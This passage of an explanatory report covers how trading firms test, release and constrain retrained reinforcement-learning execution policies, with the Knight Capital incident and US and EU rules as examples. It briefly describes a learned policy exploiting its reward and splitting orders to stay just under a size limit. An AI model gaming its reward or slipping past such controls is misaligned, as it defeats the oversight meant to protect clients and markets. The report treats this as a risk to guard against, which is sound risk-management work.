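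They suggest that DDPG did worse after retraining because they had tuned the original version individually, and it is hard to find settings that suit every window. The paper describes no separate validation period for the agents. If test results influenced the tuning, the 55.5 per cent was partly due to luck in the choice of settings, and some of the fall was regression to the mean rather than damage from retraining. The bitcoin futures test described earlier did not show a clear benefit from retraining either.

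### Releasing a new version

A firm could release a retrained policy in five steps:

1. Test it on a frozen set of past orders that includes crises and that nobody used to train or choose it.
2. Compare its costs with those of the current policy and a TWAP schedule on the same orders. Check the average, the worst 5 per cent of orders and each group of stocks.
3. Connect it to live market data and record the orders it would send, without sending them.
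4. Give it a small, randomly chosen share of live orders.
5. Return to the previous version if results cross a limit that the firm wrote down before the release.

Crises are rare, and one reserved for testing can't be used for training. A developer could train on 2008 and test on March 2020, though a policy that handles one may fail in the other. Repeated use also makes the test set less reliable, as it does any hold-out set. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some firms deliberately tested on stressed periods and quickly added new ones. After adding a period, a firm should rerun the current policy as well as the retrained one, so that both face the same test.

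Comparing two policies on the same simulated orders removes much of the noise. If the difference in their costs has a standard deviation of 1 cent a share, about 155 orders are enough to detect a change of 0.2 cents with the error rate and power used earlier. A live trial with separate orders, where costs have a standard deviation of 5 cents a share, would need about 7,700 orders in each group.

The comparison with TWAP protects against a slow decline. If a firm accepts any candidate that is less than 0.1 cents a share worse than its predecessor, the losses could add up to nearly 1 cent a share over ten releases. The TWAP schedule stays the same, so the firm would see the policy's advantage over it shrink.

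Running the policy without sending its orders can uncover stale data, wrong input scaling and absurd order sizes. It can't measure market impact, and the firm has to assume which limit orders would have filled.

A small live trial fills that gap but detects only large problems. If a desk with 50 orders a day sends a tenth of them to the new policy, the trial covers 100 orders in 20 days. With a standard deviation of 5 cents, it can reliably detect a deterioration of about 1.3 cents. If the firm reverts to the old version whenever the new one is more than 0.5 cents worse than the control group, it will reject 83 per cent of policies that are truly 1 cent worse, but also 17 per cent of those that are equally good. Raising the limit to 1.5 cents nearly eliminates false rejections but catches only 17 per cent of the policies that are 1 cent worse. The lower limit is probably the better choice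 while the old policy still works, because a false rejection then does little harm beyond the delay.

### Limits outside the policy

A separate program should check every order before it leaves the firm. The program's limits don't depend on the reward, so they still apply when the policy has learned to exploit the reward.

| Control | Example | Weakness when used alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order size | No child order above 5,000 shares | The policy can send many smaller orders |
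| Price | No purchase more than 1% above a reference price | The policy's own purchases can raise the reference |
| Participation | At most 10% of market volume | The order may not finish if volume falls |
| Loss | Stop after losing $100,000 | The money is already lost |

Suppose a price check compares each order with the latest price, and each purchase raises that price by 0.3 per cent. Twenty purchases can then raise the price by about 6 per cent without breaking the limit. A second check against the arrival price would stop this.

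If the policy's trades are limited to 10 per cent of market volume, slippage against the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) understates the policy's extra cost relative to other traders by at most a tenth.

The training simulator should include these limits. Otherwise the policy first encounters rejected orders in live trading, and it may send the same order repeatedly. But a policy trained with a 5,000-share limit per order may learn to send a stream of 4,999-share orders, so the firm also needs limits on totals over time.

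When the policy misbehaves, the firm can hand the rest of the order to a simple schedule, such as time-weighted average price (TWAP). If the policy has bought 40,000 of 100,000 shares with half an hour left, a TWAP schedule would buy the remaining 60,000 at 2,000 shares a minute. The schedule should run on separate software with its own limits, and it needs the correct remaining quantity. If the firm cancels a 500-share order but 300 shares trade before the cancellation arrives, a schedule that counts all 500 as unfilled will buy 300 too many.

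A kill switch cancels all open orders and should also block new ones. It is the right choice when the price data or order software is faulty, because the simple schedule may then fail too.

### Stopping halfway through an order

A kill switch does not reverse completed trades or finish the client's order. In the same example, suppose that the price paid rises by 1 cent a share for every 1,000 shares bought per minute. Buying the remaining 60,000 shares over 30 minutes then costs an extra 2 cents a share, or $1,200. If the firm stops for 15 minutes and has to buy them all in the 15 minutes left, the extra cost is 4 cents a share, or $2,400.

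The price risk is much larger. A $166 share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent typically moves about 65 cents up or down in 15 minutes, a gain or loss of $39,000 on 60,000 shares. If the policy was only overpaying by 5 cents a share, letting it trade for those 15 minutes would have cost $1,500. Switching to TWAP immediately avoids both the overpayment and the pause.

Stopping can also leave the firm with half of a hedged position. Suppose a pairs-trading strategy has bought $1 million of one cryptocurrency and stops before shorting $1 million of the other. If both prices fall by 10 per cent, the firm loses $100,000 instead of almost nothing. A market maker that stops quoting is still exposed to price changes in its inventory. The firm should decide in advance who will manage such positions and how.

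### Knight Capital's faulty release

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a US broker, led to a loss of more than $460 million. The incident did not involve a learned policy, but similar release failures could affect one. This account follows the findings in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

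Knight's order router split parent orders into child orders. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how much of each parent order had been filled, and did not retest Power Peg. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the installation, so that server ran Power Peg when the programme started. The router turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unintended long positions and $3.15 billion in unintended short positions.

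Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block further orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed that limit within a second. Knight also had a price limit, but it did not apply to these orders because they arrived before the opening.

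Knight's attempted rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Rolling back is safe only if the earlier version works with the orders and settings now in use. For a learned policy, that means restoring the network, its input statistics and the surrounding software together.

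In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Knight's slippage against VWAP there would have been less than half the gap between its prices and everyone else's.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million the year before, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data for live quotes. It fixed that system but didn't check more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. A firm makes a similar mistake if it adds each failure to its test set but never looks for related failures.

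### Duties in the US and the EU

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers direct access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The EU's counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6.

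| Subject | US rule | EU regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New versions | A general duty to control risks, which the SEC applied to Knight's code releases | Testing outside the live system, approval by a designated person, limits set before deployment and a record of each material change |
| Order limits | Credit or capital thresholds, and checks on price, size and duplicate orders | Limits on price, value, volume, messages and repeated executions, plus market and credit risk limits |
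| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Shutdown | No kill switch named | Immediate cancellation of any or all open orders, and a plan to shut down without disrupting the market |
| Annual review | Certified by the chief executive | Approved by senior management |

The US rule requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of their financial limits, so a broker cannot leave them to a customer or to the company that supplied the policy. Under the EU regulation, a strategy must switch off after it has run a set number of times and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

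Automatic blocks matter because even a prompt alert may come too late. When Knight lost control of its trading, its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds.

The EU regulation also requires an annual test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The test checks whether systems can handle the load, so a policy could pass it while making poor decisions. A separate provision requires that testing methods ensure algorithms work effectively in stressed markets, but it sets no standard for how well they must trade. A policy that overpays by half a cent a share on every order could stay within all the order limits in the table.

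### Supervisory reviews in 2025 and 2026

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if each retraining raises a policy's average order size by 1 per cent, the size doubles after 70 retrainings. A firm can catch this by comparing each version with the last fully tested one, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

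ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader but allow an override. It considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. Traders must not get around a hard block by splitting the rejected order into smaller ones. A learned policy that sends 4,999-share orders under a 5,000-share limit would raise the same concern.

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports on ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate limits that applied before orders reached the market, and the firms generally introduced new algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades. Testing was less consistent. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and some firms had not clearly defined which changes counted as material. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are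 formal assurances that they would make the required progress. The review covers trading algorithms in general and gives no separate results for learned policies.

The Bank of England is looking at effects beyond the individual firm. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank is running scenario analyses and simulations, and working with foreign counterparts to understand how AI agents might affect trading. MLex's *UK prudential regulator signals tougher scrutiny of ties to principal trading firms* (2026) reports that the Bank is also examining banks' exposure to trading firms more closely, because a failure of such a firm's controls could cause a bank losses within a single day.
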